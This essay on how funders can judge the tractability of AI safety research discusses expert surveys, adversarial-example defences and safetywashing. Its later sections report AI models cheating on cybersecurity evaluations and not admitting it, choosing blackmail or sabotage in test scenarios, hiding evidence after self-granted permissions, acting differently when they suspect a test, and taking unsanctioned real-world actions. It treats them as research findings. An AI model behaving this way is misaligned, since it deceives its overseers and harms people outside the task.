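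Hardly anyone had expected a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis so soon. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* that shortly before the announcement, the forecasting site Metaculus predicted a solution around 2035, and that as recently as July its forecast had been in the 2040s. Five weeks before the proof, the mathematician Terence Tao had suggested "maybe 2050".

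Past effort would have been a poor guide. Suppose that in 2025 someone had measured R in years of work by mathematicians, assumed that the total was growing by 3% a year, and set b/R at 1,000. The next doubling would have taken 23 years and had a 10% chance of success. That calculation assumes the next doubling will be more of the same kind of work. Instead, mathematicians gained a new kind of resource that nobody knows how to convert into years of human work. Claude may have done the equivalent of many doublings in a few months, which would support Kwa's guess, or it may have found a route that needed far less work than anyone expected.

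Failed attempts by AI went out of date even faster. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (August 2026) described an unsuccessful attempt on the hypothesis by an unreleased version of Claude. The attempt did improve a longstanding lower bound on the share of the function's zeros that fit the hypothesis. The failure alone gave almost no indication of what would happen in November, but this partial result was a sign that the new resource was working.

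The lack of a plan of attack can be temporary too. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* recounts that in March 2026, Tao said a proof would probably need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. Alpöge says that he brought two quite different ideas together in a simplified setting and guided the work towards the right analogy, and that Claude then went far beyond him.

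One proof can't establish how tractability varies across problems, and mathematics is unusually favourable to AI because a computer can check the answer. Understanding AI raises the possibility that the abilities involved don't extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding. No program can certify that a household robot will never scald anyone, and measuring how often it does requires trials with real robots in kitchens. AI might therefore make it much cheaper to devise a safety method while leaving the cost of testing it about the same. A funder should estimate the two costs separately, and revise the estimate for devising the method whenever AI models improve substantially.

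### When current spending is close to zero

A doubling of resources is a useful unit only if a problem already receives a reasonable amount. If the world spends nothing on a problem, a doubling adds nothing, and if it spends $10,000 a year, a doubling adds only another $10,000, which would hardly pay for a robot and the computing power to study the problem.

One commenter on Kwa's post gives the example of COVID-19 vaccines. When the disease emerged, nobody had spent anything on a vaccine for it. Increasing spending from $1 million to $2 million would have had almost no chance of solving the problem, because $2 million couldn't have paid to distribute doses to billions of people, whereas increasing it from $100 billion to $200 billion would have had a good chance. Early money can still be worthwhile if it attracts later money, but in this case much more was obviously coming anyway.

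Another commenter argues that when a problem is extremely neglected, there is often a hidden obstacle. A funder with a brilliant plan for reducing air pollution in China might be unable to carry it out because of rules on foreign funding. There may also be nobody to give the money to. The commenter rejected adaptation to extreme heat as a possible cause for funders after failing to find any organisations working on it. A funder could pay to set some up, but the first few doublings of funding would go towards that before any money reduced the harm.

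Cotton-Barratt's model can handle this if the funder takes into account a, the lowest plausible cost. Suppose a safety method will cost between $1 million and $1 billion, and people have spent $10,000 so far. Using $10,000 as R in the doubling formula gives a 6% chance that the next doubling will succeed. The true chance is zero, because $20,000 is still far below the lowest plausible cost. Raising the total to $10 million would give a chance of ln(10) / ln(1,000), or 33%, whereas ignoring the minimum would give 60%.

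80,000 Hours assumes that at least $1 million already goes to any problem unless a comprehensive search shows otherwise, mainly because obscure work is easy to miss. The assumption also prevents extreme scores, such as a field looking 100 times more neglected because an assessor found only $10,000 of spending.

For a very small field, asking what a particular sum would achieve is simpler. O'Brien and colleagues did this when they asked experts about $10 million over two years. Suppose the method in the example could prevent 5% of the $1 billion in harm from household robots, or $50 million. A $10 million programme with a 33% chance of producing the method would prevent about $17 million of harm on average, or about $1.70 per dollar spent. A $500,000 programme would have no chance of producing it, and would be worth funding only for what researchers learned or for the further money it attracted.

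## Finding research directions and judging whether they will yield results

The 33% chance of success in the last example came from a formula that doesn't account for how the researchers would spend the money. A funder can usually learn more by looking at the work itself. Scientists who have written about choosing problems suggest checking whether a direction has a plan of attack and a first result, whether a method from another field will work in this one, and whether the team can test the riskiest step cheaply and measure its progress. A funder who can't judge these things can ask experts, but needs to read their answers carefully.

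### Drawing up a list

Alon (2009) writes in *How To Choose a Good Scientific Problem* that taking the first problem that comes to mind is a common mistake. New students and postdocs in his biology lab must spend three months reading, discussing and planning before they commit to a problem. Projects that seem likely to take months typically take years, so he thinks a week spent choosing can save months later.

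Michael Fischbach, a bioengineer at Stanford, teaches a course on the subject and developed the course with his late mentor, Christopher Walsh. According to Stanford News' *How to pick* (2024), he encourages students to brainstorm for months, and gives them prompts because a blank sheet of paper paralyses people. Students might ask how to improve an existing process, how to get from the present situation to a future one, or what works now and what doesn't. For hijacked household robots, those prompts might suggest speeding up existing intrusion alarms, designing a robot that obeys only people with a physical key, and studying hijackings that current safeguards failed to stop.

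Even a careful list of research directions will have gaps. O'Brien and colleagues drew up the 105 areas in their survey from published reviews and talks with about 15 specialists, and their respondents still suggested 16 more.

Alon narrows down a list of problems by plotting them on two axes, feasibility and interest. He measures feasibility by how long a project should take with the lab's skills and equipment. Interest means how much new knowledge he expects from the project. If one problem beats another on both axes, he crosses out the worse one. The remaining problems form what economists call a Pareto front.

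A safety funder could judge directions by how much harm they might prevent instead of how interesting they are. Suppose that padding a household robot's arms would take one year and prevent $20 million of harm, detecting hijackings would take two years and prevent $50 million, and building a reliable emergency stop would take four years and prevent $300 million. The funder could then rule out a ten-year attempt to prove mathematically that the robot can't hurt anyone, which would prevent $250 million, because the emergency stop would prevent more harm in less time.

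The chart doesn't show which of the remaining three to choose. Alon thinks the choice depends partly on the researcher's career stage. A new graduate student needs an easy problem, because early success builds confidence. A new lab head, who will spend at least ten years in a field, may want a grand challenge that splits into many smaller projects. A problem that suits a student may therefore do little for the field, and Fischbach warns against choosing a problem just because it is easy.

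Funding affects these judgements too. *From 'making lists' to conducting 'well-rounded' studies*, a study of soil microbial ecologists, builds on the sociologist Joan Fujimura's idea of "do-able" problems. Whether a problem seems do-able depends on the people, materials and time a group can get now, how risky the project looks, and how many papers it might produce. Many groups lack stable funding, so they usually have to choose problems that fit the available grants. If most grants last two years, two-year problems will look do-able, so a funder who asks scientists what is tractable may get answers that reflect its own grants.

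### Having a plan of attack

The remark about time travel and teleportation that Kwa borrowed comes from a 1986 talk to engineers and scientists. In the published transcript, *You and Your Research*, Hamming (2008) argues that a problem is important because someone has a "reasonable attack" on it, not because of its consequences. In ITN terms, this makes tractability part of importance, so a funder who took his list of important problems and then discounted them for low tractability would count tractability twice.

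The biologist Peter Medawar expressed a similar idea: "Good scientists study the most important problems they think they can solve." *A Quest for Knowledge*, an economics paper that quotes him, points out that how important a problem is and how solvable it is both depend on what people already know. The paper models research as a search that takes effort and may fail, and the effort required depends on how well existing knowledge guides the researcher.

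A discovery elsewhere can therefore suddenly provide a way to attack a problem. Hamming observed that most great scientists keep 10 to 20 important problems in mind while they wait for a way to attack them, and drop everything else when a new idea bears on one. He repeated a story, which he couldn't vouch for, that physicists at Berkeley already had data showing nuclear fission but were too busy building equipment to analyse it. European researchers discovered fission first. A funder could keep a similar list of important problems that nobody knows how to approach, and review it whenever the tools improve.

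Researchers can also find an attack by changing the problem. Bell Labs wouldn't give Hamming the large staff that other organisations used to program their computers by hand. He asked whether the machines could write the programs themselves, which led him to start working on automatic programming very early.

Hamming doesn't define a "reasonable attack", but one workable test for a research proposal is whether the team can name its first experiment and say what it would do after each likely result. A team working on hijacked robots might record a robot's internal signals while it obeys its owner and while it obeys an intruder, then train a program to distinguish the two. If that works in one home, the team will try others, and if it fails, the team will examine network traffic instead. "Give the robot good values" doesn't pass this test because it doesn't specify a first experiment. When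 nobody has a plan, researchers can pick a small task that would be easy for anyone who understood the subject and see where they get stuck.

Passing the test is fairly weak evidence, since plenty of sensible plans fail.

### First results and borrowed methods

A first result is stronger evidence, because it shows that at least one version of a method has worked somewhere. A first failure is less informative. Steinhardt (2018), a machine-learning researcher, argues in *Research as a Stochastic Decision Process* that people who see an experiment fail tend to conclude that the whole approach doesn't work, when they may have tried only 0.1% of the ways to carry it out. If an approach has three steps and ten ways to do each, there are 1,000 combinations. When the steps depend on one another, the team may see no sign of progress until it gets all three right.

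Steinhardt therefore asks why each attempt failed and looks for a reason that would rule out many versions at once. He once spent months on approaches that were all failing for the same reason, although after a couple of weeks he already had the data to see this.

If a team reports that three different programs couldn't spot hijacked robots, a funder should only slightly lower their estimate of the chance that the research will yield results. The estimate should fall much more if the team reports that a robot's internal signals look the same whether or not it has been hijacked, because the intruder gives ordinary instructions such as "open the back door". In that case, no program that sees only those signals could work.

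Success can also mislead if many teams try a method and only the lucky ones publish. If a useless method has a 5% chance of looking good in a small trial and 20 teams try it, there is a 64% chance that at least one will get an encouraging result. A funder should ask how many attempts came before the success and whether anyone else has repeated the result.

When a field has no results of its own, results from a neighbouring field can partly take their place. In the survey by O'Brien and colleagues, several respondents suggested that people who test AI models should borrow from experimental psychology, where researchers have long experience of checking whether a test measures what it is supposed to. A borrowed method's value depends on whether the conditions that made it work still hold. For example, a program that reviews a chatbot's answers can spend two seconds on each, but that could be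 too long for a robot, which could drop a kettle in that time. A funder should therefore separately check each transfer that the Physical AI Safety Institute expects.

Fischbach warns against starting with a tool and then looking for a problem to use it on. Someone interested in both AI and climate change might assume they should combine the two, even if AI doesn't help with the part of the climate problem they care about. Similarly, a team with expertise in interpreting language models might look for a robot problem that suits its methods and miss one that injures more people.

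### Testing the riskiest step early

Most projects have several steps that must all succeed. Steinhardt used to begin with the easiest, but often he then found that the hard part was impossible and had to throw most of the work away. Starting with the hardest step is an improvement, but "hard" can mean either that a step is likely to fail or that it takes a long time. He recommends starting with the steps that give the most information per unit of time.

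Suppose that the project to detect hijacked robots has two steps:

- **Recordings:** collecting 1,000 hours of data from robots in people's homes. This costs $400,000 and has a 90% chance of success.
- **Signal test:** finding out in the laboratory whether a hijacking changes the robot's internal signals at all. This costs $50,000 and has a 40% chance of success.

The team learns whether a step has worked only at the end of it, and gives up after any failure. The expected cost is the cost of the first step plus the cost of the second step multiplied by the chance of reaching it:

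recordings first: $400,000 + 0.9 × $50,000 = $445,000

signal test first: $50,000 + 0.4 × $400,000 = $210,000

If the two steps are independent, the chance that both succeed is 36% in either order. A funder who backed many such projects would pay about $1.24 million per success if the teams made the recordings first, but about $580,000, roughly half as much, if they did the signal test first.

Sometimes a short task should come before a longer one that is more likely to fail. Steinhardt gives the example of a 30-minute task with a 90% chance of success and a four-hour task with a 40% chance. Doing the short task first has a 10% chance of saving the 240 minutes the long one would take, or 24 minutes on average. Doing the long task first has a 60% chance of saving 30 minutes, or 18 on average. The short task should therefore go first, even though the long one is six times as likely to fail.

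The general rule is to divide each step's chance of failure by the time it takes, then do the steps in order from the highest result to the lowest. This order minimizes the expected total time for any number of independent steps, because swapping two neighbouring steps that are in the wrong order always lowers the expected time. Steinhardt thinks this kind of calculation becomes unmanageable with more than a few steps because the number of possible orders grows so fast, but sorting the steps this way makes it unnecessary to compare every order.

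His own solution for longer projects is to assume that a failure could become apparent at any moment during a step, at a constant rate λ. The chance of getting through a step of length t without a failure is then e^(−λt). Setting this equal to the step's chance of success, p, gives

λ = ln(1/p) / t

The researcher does the step with the highest λ first. In Steinhardt's example, λ is 0.0035 per minute for the short task and 0.0038 for the long one, so the long task now comes first. He expects both assumptions about when failures appear to be somewhat wrong in practice. The order hardly matters when the two methods disagree by such a small margin.

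Sometimes the steps have to be done in a certain order. A team can't train a program on data it hasn't collected. In that case, Steinhardt suggests "de-risking" every step before carrying out any in full, by finding a quick way to tell whether each is feasible. Before preparing a large dataset, for example, he would download a few thousand examples and look through some by hand. The robot team could spend a day recording in one kitchen before it asks for $400,000.

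Steinhardt's evidence that this works is mostly his own career. He made little progress for more than a year, then adopted the approach and finished a project every four months on average, though he had made other changes too. He admits that nobody can estimate the probabilities well. However, rough estimates are often enough. In the robot example, starting with the signal test would take less work on average even if its chance of success were 98%.

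An early test may also reveal a better problem. In Alon's account of a typical project, researchers start with a question and an expected answer, and then their experiments stop working and their assumptions prove wrong. During this period, which he calls "the cloud", they may notice a different problem that is more interesting and more feasible than the original. A grant that pays only for the original plan would prevent the team from switching.

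### Measuring progress

Steinhardt suggests two measurements that help researchers tell whether they are making progress and often take little effort. A baseline is the score that a simple or off-the-shelf method achieves. A ceiling is an upper limit on how well a system could perform, which researchers can estimate by cheating, such as by giving one component information it wouldn't have in real use.

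For hijacked robots, the baseline might be an alarm that stops the robot whenever it moves unusually fast. Suppose this prevents 30% of injuries in staged hijackings. To find the ceiling, researchers signal the robot at the exact moment each hijacking begins. The robot still prevents only 80% of injuries, because it can't always stop in time. If a new detection method prevents 50%, it has closed two-fifths of the gap between the baseline and the ceiling.

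The ceiling also gives an early estimate of how much of the problem the work could solve. Here, even perfect detection would leave a fifth of the injuries from hijackings, and the team can learn this before building a detector.

A score like this can improve without making anyone safer, for instance if real intruders behave differently from staged ones. Insisting on measurable progress also favours research whose main product is a measurement. A team writing a test for dangerous behaviour will have something to show after two years, while a team trying to remove its cause may not.

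### The 2025 expert survey

O'Brien and colleagues invited 515 researchers to take part in their survey, which the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) published in May 2025. Most had written publications that the team had chosen as examples of work in each of the 105 areas. Between December 2024 and March 2025, 53 of the 515 completed at least one assessment, a response rate of about 10%.

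Each respondent picked one or more of 20 categories, such as robustness or privacy, and rated the areas in them from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree) on the survey's two statements, one about reducing severe harm and one about measurable advances from $10 million over two years. They made 546 assessments in total, about ten per person and five per area.

The table gives the six areas with the highest products of importance and tractability, followed by five that respondents considered important but harder. The number of ratings is in brackets.

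| Area | Importance | Tractability | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting the abilities that emerge as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
| Testing models for dangerous chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear knowledge | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
| Testing for deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
| Monitoring AI agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
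| Testing hacking ability | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 19.13 |
| Detecting hidden or unmeasured abilities | 4.38 (16) | 4.25 (16) | 18.59 |
| Understanding how language models reason | 5.00 (3) | 3.50 (4) | 17.50 |
| Confidential computing (secure hardware that keeps a model's data private) | 4.57 (7) | 3.43 (7) | 15.67 |
| Securing the hardware and software supply chain | 4.57 (7) | 3.00 (6) | 13.71 |
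| Controlling access to models | 4.75 (4) | 2.75 (4) | 13.06 |
| Preventing models from copying themselves elsewhere | 4.00 (4) | 2.75 (4) | 11.00 |

Access control has the largest gap between the two ratings. Its tractability rating of 2.75 lies between "disagree" and "neutral", so respondents doubted that $10 million would make much difference. They may still have known how to approach the work, since the area includes well-defined jobs such as requiring several people to authorise access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). O'Brien and colleagues attribute part of the difficulty to work that spans hardware, software and machine learning.

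Nine of the fifteen highest-ranked areas concern evaluating, detecting or monitoring harms. O'Brien and colleagues interpret this as a preference for practical work over theory, and theoretical areas did rank lowest. But the word "measurable" in the tractability statement probably also raised the rankings of these nine areas, since a new test provides a measurement almost by definition.

### How far to trust the ratings

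Eight of the top fifteen areas have only three or four ratings per question. If one of the four people who rated the tractability of forecasting new abilities had scored it two points lower, the area would have dropped from first place to fifth. The results for monitoring agents and detecting hidden abilities are more reliable, because they have nine and sixteen ratings respectively and the raters mostly agreed.

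An average rating can also hide disagreement. Twelve experts rated the tractability of building AI systems that engineers can formally verify as safe. The mean was 3.33, which looks like mild approval, but the standard deviation was 1.7 on a scale only four points wide. Some evidently thought $10 million would achieve a great deal, and others almost nothing. A funder would learn more from their reasons than from the mean.

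O'Brien and colleagues say that their list of the fifteen most promising areas includes only those averaging at least 4 for both importance and tractability, but two of the fifteen score lower on tractability: the safety of interactions between AI agents (3.86) and understanding how language models reason (3.50). The reasoning area also appears on their list of important but less tractable areas. Communication and transparency between agents, and designing AI to accommodate several value systems, both meet the rule but are missing. The published list is the top fifteen areas by the product of the two scores, so a funder who cares about tractability should check the tractability scores separately.

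The respondents were also rating their own fields. That makes them well informed, but people who have spent years on a subject may overestimate what more money would do for it. The survey was anonymous, so O'Brien and colleagues couldn't check for this bias.

They report that 52 of the 53 respondents gave at least one area a 4 or higher for both importance and tractability, and they consider this a strong signal for funders. But a respondent had to rate only one area that highly to be counted, and it would be surprising if the experts had found nothing worth funding. Suppose each area independently had a 30% chance of getting both high marks from a respondent. Someone who rated ten areas would still have a 97% chance of giving at least one of them both high marks.

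The survey specifies a sum of money and a period but doesn't estimate what share of a problem the money would solve. Two experts could both strongly agree that $10 million would bring significant advances while one expects it to solve 1% of the problem and the other 20%. The answers date from before April 2025, so they can't reflect how much cheaper AI has since made some kinds of research.

### Where robots appear

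One of the 105 areas, "Robotics and embodied AI safety", covers control systems, fail-safe mechanisms and sensors for machines such as autonomous vehicles, drones and household robots. It has no score because O'Brien and colleagues left out 29 areas where two or fewer people had rated importance or tractability.

A funder can learn very little from this about whether robot safety is tractable. Every area under fairness, accountability, ethics and privacy went unranked for the same reason, though these are well-known subjects. O'Brien and colleagues concentrated on language models and recruited accordingly. They also put robotics in a category for systems other than large language models, which may have put off people who work on robot foundation models, since many of those models were developed from ones trained on images and text.

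The closest area with a score is the use of control theory to keep AI systems stable and safe in changing physical environments. It ranked 72nd out of 76, with 3.09 for importance and 2.60 for tractability, from ten or eleven ratings. This is discouraging for one traditional approach to machine safety, but we can't infer from it how the same experts would rate, for example, testing whether a robot foundation model refuses dangerous instructions. To find out, a funder could ask people who work on these robots to rate the two statements and estimate what share of the harm the money would prevent.

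### Other expert assessments

A 2026 agenda for AI security supports the survey's finding that important work is often hard. The AI security company Irregular wrote it with the research organisation RAND and several others, drawing on more than 20 experts from AI labs, industry, government and academia. Irregular's *Introducing AI Security Priorities* explains that the agenda ranks priorities separately by importance and by cost-effectiveness. The most cost-effective are basic tools that the field lacks, such as shared resources, ways of assessing security, and procedures for responding to incidents. The most important tend to need government-scale action or deep technical research, for example on making confidential computing widely usable. Many of these are among the hardest to carry out, and Irregular says no single organisation could take on all of them.

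The tests for a single research direction can easily miss the difficulty of getting people to agree. A partnership between AI labs and a government may have a clear plan, successful precedents in other industries and no scientific uncertainty, and still fail because one partner won't sign. For work like this, trying the riskiest step early may mean calling the people whose agreement the plan needs.

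MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* is a larger expert study, but it is less useful here because the experts didn't rate the tractability of research. It surveyed 272 experts about 24 kinds of risk, using the Delphi method, in which participants can revise their answers after seeing the group's. The experts rated how severe each risk was, who was most vulnerable to it and who was responsible for dealing with it.

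The closest the study comes to a tractability rating is its pair of scenarios for 2025 to 2030. If organisations and governments add no new protections, the experts give 18 of the 24 risks a 10% or greater chance of causing a catastrophe, such as more than a million deaths or $100 billion of damage. If they make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts, the study lists only five risks that stay above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and the centralisation of power.

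The other 13 risks are not necessarily the tractable ones, because MIT attached no budget to these efforts, which include action by companies and governments as well as research. Counting the risks above a threshold also doesn't show how far each one fell. A risk that went from 11% to 9% would drop off the list, while one that went from 40% to 12% would stay on it.

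## Checking that research results make AI systems safer

A research direction can have a plan, encouraging early results and a score that rises every year, while the harm it was meant to reduce stays about the same. Work on adversarial examples is the best-documented case.

### A decade of work on adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone altered slightly so that a model gets it wrong. In 2013, *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, by Christian Szegedy and colleagues, showed that changes too small for a person to notice could make an image classifier mislabel a photograph. The problem looked very tractable. Researchers settled on a precise definition, in which the attacker may change each pixel by no more than a small fixed amount. They had free data and a score that a student with one graphics card could improve, and they wrote thousands of papers.

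Many of the defences in those papers didn't work. In 2017 Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner broke ten methods for detecting adversarial examples. A year later, in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Anish Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences that a leading conference had just accepted. Seven shared a flaw that made the usual attacks fail without making the model any more robust, and they defeated six of these completely and the seventh partly. In 2020 Carlini and another group broke 13 more. The inventors had mostly checked that their defences survived existing attacks, but a real attacker can study a defence and adapt to it.

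Researchers made some real progress. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories, the best model of 2017 correctly classified about 46% of images altered to fool it. By 2024 Brian Bartoldson and colleagues had reached about 74%, and they estimated that people would score near 90% on images altered in the same way. If 90% is the ceiling, researchers had closed nearly two-thirds of the 2017 gap.

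But Justin Gilmer and colleagues pointed out in 2018 that real attackers seldom need to keep their changes invisible. Someone who wants to get a banned picture past a filter can crop it or choose a different picture. Researchers had limited attacks to small changes largely because this made the problem precise, so closing two-thirds of the gap under that limit may have prevented very little harm.

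Javier Rando, Carlini and two co-authors reviewed the field's record in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (2025). They think language models have made the problems harder because nobody can define a harmful answer as exactly as a mislabelled photograph, attackers can type anything, and researchers struggle to tell whether an attack has succeeded. Rando and his co-authors warn that another decade of work may bring no meaningful progress. Later that year, Milad Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested 12 recent defences for language models in *The Attacker Moves Second*. Most of the defences' developers had reported that attacks almost never succeeded, but attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

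A funder who judged this field by its publications in 2018 would have rated it among the most tractable in AI safety. The field's most useful product may be the rule that anyone who proposes a defence should try hard to break it or pay someone else to try.

### Capability gains that pass for safety gains

A safety score can also rise because models are getting better at everything. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Richard Ren, Steven Basart and colleagues measured how often this happens. They combined dozens of language models' scores on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning into one capability score per model, using the weighted average that captured most of the variation between models. They ranked the models by capability and by each safety test, and calculated the correlation between the capability ranking and each safety ranking. A correlation of 1 means the order is identical, and 0 means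 the rankings are unrelated.

Scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats popular misconceptions, had a correlation of about 0.8 with capability. The scoring formula could matter as much as the subject being tested. Of two measures of whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy, the Brier score, which also rewards correct answers, correlated strongly with capability, while a measure of the mismatch alone hardly did. On a test of knowledge useful for making weapons, more capable models tended to look less safe.

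Developers will pay for capability anyway, so a funder has to separate a safety method's effect from improvements that would have happened without it. Suppose a household robot refuses 60% of dangerous instructions this year, and next year's model, with a new safety method, refuses 80%. If next year's model would have refused 75% without the method, the method accounts for only five of the 20 percentage points.

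A high correlation between models' capabilities and their scores on a safety benchmark doesn't prove that safety research had no effect on the scores. The companies with the most capable models may also do the most safety training, so comparing models from different companies can't separate the effects of capability and safety training. Researchers can isolate the effect of a safety method by training the same model with and without it.

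Capability research that makes models safer is also not a problem in itself. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) considers the view that market demand will make AI safe, because people who use it for critical work will pay to make it reliable. The essay partly agrees, but adds that markets take time to adapt and the technical work takes time too. Safety research might then be worth funding because it brings an improvement forward by, say, two years, and the funder should count only those two years of benefit.

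Some problems don't shrink as models improve. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested five leading models in 475 cybersecurity runs each and looked for cheating, such as looking up answers online or getting round network restrictions. According to Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026), all five cheated, and the stronger models were no more or less prone to it. The institute attributes the differences between models mainly to how developers train them. Extra safety money is therefore better spent on reducing cheating than on improving a score that follows capability. Cheating also makes other results less reliable because, as UK AISI notes, a model may appear to have completed a difficult task when it has exploited the test instead.

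Total risk can rise even when a model's behaviour really improves. Anthropic described Claude Mythos Preview, which it gave only to selected organisations in April 2026, as its best-aligned model so far and also probably its greatest alignment risk. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* explains that the added risk comes from the model's greater abilities. If a new model misbehaves half as often but each incident does ten times the damage, expected harm rises fivefold.

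### Fixes that work only in the tested setting

Anthropic's attempt to stop its models from blackmailing people shows how a high score can mislead and how researchers can discover that it has. In three tests, a model plays an AI agent at a fictional organisation and has a goal it could advance by blackmail, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 took the unethical option in an average of 22% of cases across the tests. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared several kinds of further training.

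| Further training | Amount of text (tokens) | Unethical choices |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Cases like the test, where the AI declines the unethical option | 30 million | 15% |
| The same kind of cases, with more ethical reasoning in the replies | 30 million | about 3% |
| More of those reasoned cases | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas of their own | 3 million | about 1% |

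The models in the last two rows did equally well on these tests, but the team also ran a broader automated audit covering many other kinds of misbehaviour. Training on cases like the test did not improve the audit results, whereas the model trained on giving advice did best on overall misbehaviour. Its training cases were also much less like the test, because the user faced the dilemma and the model only gave advice.

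Anthropic's commercial models showed the same pattern. After Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on cases like the test, the model's blackmail rate fell almost to zero. In situations far from that training, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on those cases. Kutasov and colleagues call training on the test risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without removing much of it. Such a fix has a small reachable share, and it makes the test less able to show this.

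The team has a plausible explanation for why the other training carried over. They think that when safety training doesn't cover a situation, a model falls back on what it absorbed from ordinary text, including science fiction about dangerous AI. Consistent with this, Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. In a separate experiment, training on documents about the company's constitution for Claude, along with stories of AIs behaving well, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The improvement lasted through later training by trial and error. The quality of the examples also mattered. When the team left out the step in which Claude rewrote the advice to fit the constitution, unethical choices rose from about 1% to 19%.

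Good generalisation is hard to predict from alignment training data alone. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two models on different documents about how they should behave, then gave both the same alignment training. The models could end up with different values. A funder who saw only the alignment training data could not tell the models apart.

*Teaching Claude Why* is good evidence that safety training can generalise beyond its own examples, but its audit covers a finite list of failures, and most of the experiments used small and medium-sized models. Other failures have since appeared. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes frontier models misbehaving a year after the first blackmail results, including by sabotaging code and helping with fraud. In December, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team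 priorities update* that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey leads research at the same company, so the question was evidently still open there after the successes in May.

### Karnofsky on why safety is hard to measure

In 2022 Karnofsky gave four reasons why AI safety research might look successful when it isn't. He wished it were more like car safety, where engineers crash a few test cars and learn roughly what would happen on the road. Tests of AI systems are harder to trust because a system could work out what the researchers hope to see and behave accordingly.

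He named one problem after Lance Armstrong, the cyclist who seemed unusually clean while running a sophisticated doping operation. Suppose researchers change how they train a model and then catch it deceiving them less often. The model may have become more honest, or it may have become better at lying or at judging when it would get caught.

Researchers can watch how a model behaves while they are able to shut it down or retrain it, but they can't safely find out what it would do with a real opportunity to take control. Similarly, King Lear found out what the two daughters who had flattered him were like once he had given them his kingdom and had no power over them.

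Karnofsky compared research on the models of 2022 to studying human medicine in mice, because those models weren't capable enough to deceive their supervisors in the ways that worried him. This problem has eased considerably, because safety researchers can now study concealment directly. Transformer reports that researchers testing Mythos Preview caught an early version giving itself permission to edit a file and then hiding the evidence. But Karnofsky's comparison to preparing for first contact with aliens still applies to models far beyond human ability, because researchers can't use current models to find out which methods will work on them.

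### Models that suspect a test

The Armstrong problem has become more pressing because models often notice that they are in a test. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

A model that suspects it is being tested doesn't necessarily act differently. Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal activity to look for cases where suspicion shaped a real choice. It found such cases in 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models, according to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026). Cheema objects that Anthropic gave little or no indication of whether suspicion made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

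Suppose, for example, that a model misbehaves in 10% of situations that it thinks are real and never when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test in half of its audit runs, the audit will record misbehaviour in 5% of them. If the next version suspects a test in 96% of runs, the audit will record 0.4%. The developer would see a twelvefold improvement, though the model would be just as dangerous in use.

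Tests can also make models look less safe than they are in real use. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes models that often reason about what a test is for. These models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, possibly because of what they thought the test was measuring. Models that scored better in the test still tended to do better in real use, so such tests are more useful for comparing two training methods than for estimating how often a model will cause harm.

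An incident in July 2026 shows how hard it can be to tell whether a model has improved or is just aware of being tested. UK AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking challenge on a simulated network, with real internet access and the model's cyber safeguards turned off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. Newer models behaved better when UK AISI and Anthropic investigated. The two organisations disagree over whether this is because of improved training or awareness of being tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Both had far more information than an outside funder would have.

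Researchers also cannot dismiss bad behaviour on the grounds that the model thought nothing was real. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. They recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment, whatever the model claims to believe.

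### Whether researchers pick problems because they are easy

Some critics think better measurement won't help much, because most safety researchers are working on the wrong problems. John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, compares the field to a man who looks for his keys under a streetlight because the light is better there. In *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), he argues that easy problems produce results, which attract newcomers and money, whether or not those problems could be the ones humanity must solve to survive.

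Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), makes a more specific complaint in *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* (2022). He expects that an AI's abilities will at some point extend to new situations much better than its good behaviour does. Evolution selected humans for leaving descendants, for example, but once people were clever enough they invented contraception. Soares reviews the best-known research plans and argues that nearly all fail to address this difficulty. Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, holds a similar view. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *On AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky claims that safety methods that work on weak systems won't work on powerful ones.

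If Soares is right, funders who judge tractability by whether there are useful directions to pursue could end up moving money away from the central problem, because the directions they find "amenable to progress" would keep being ones that avoid it.

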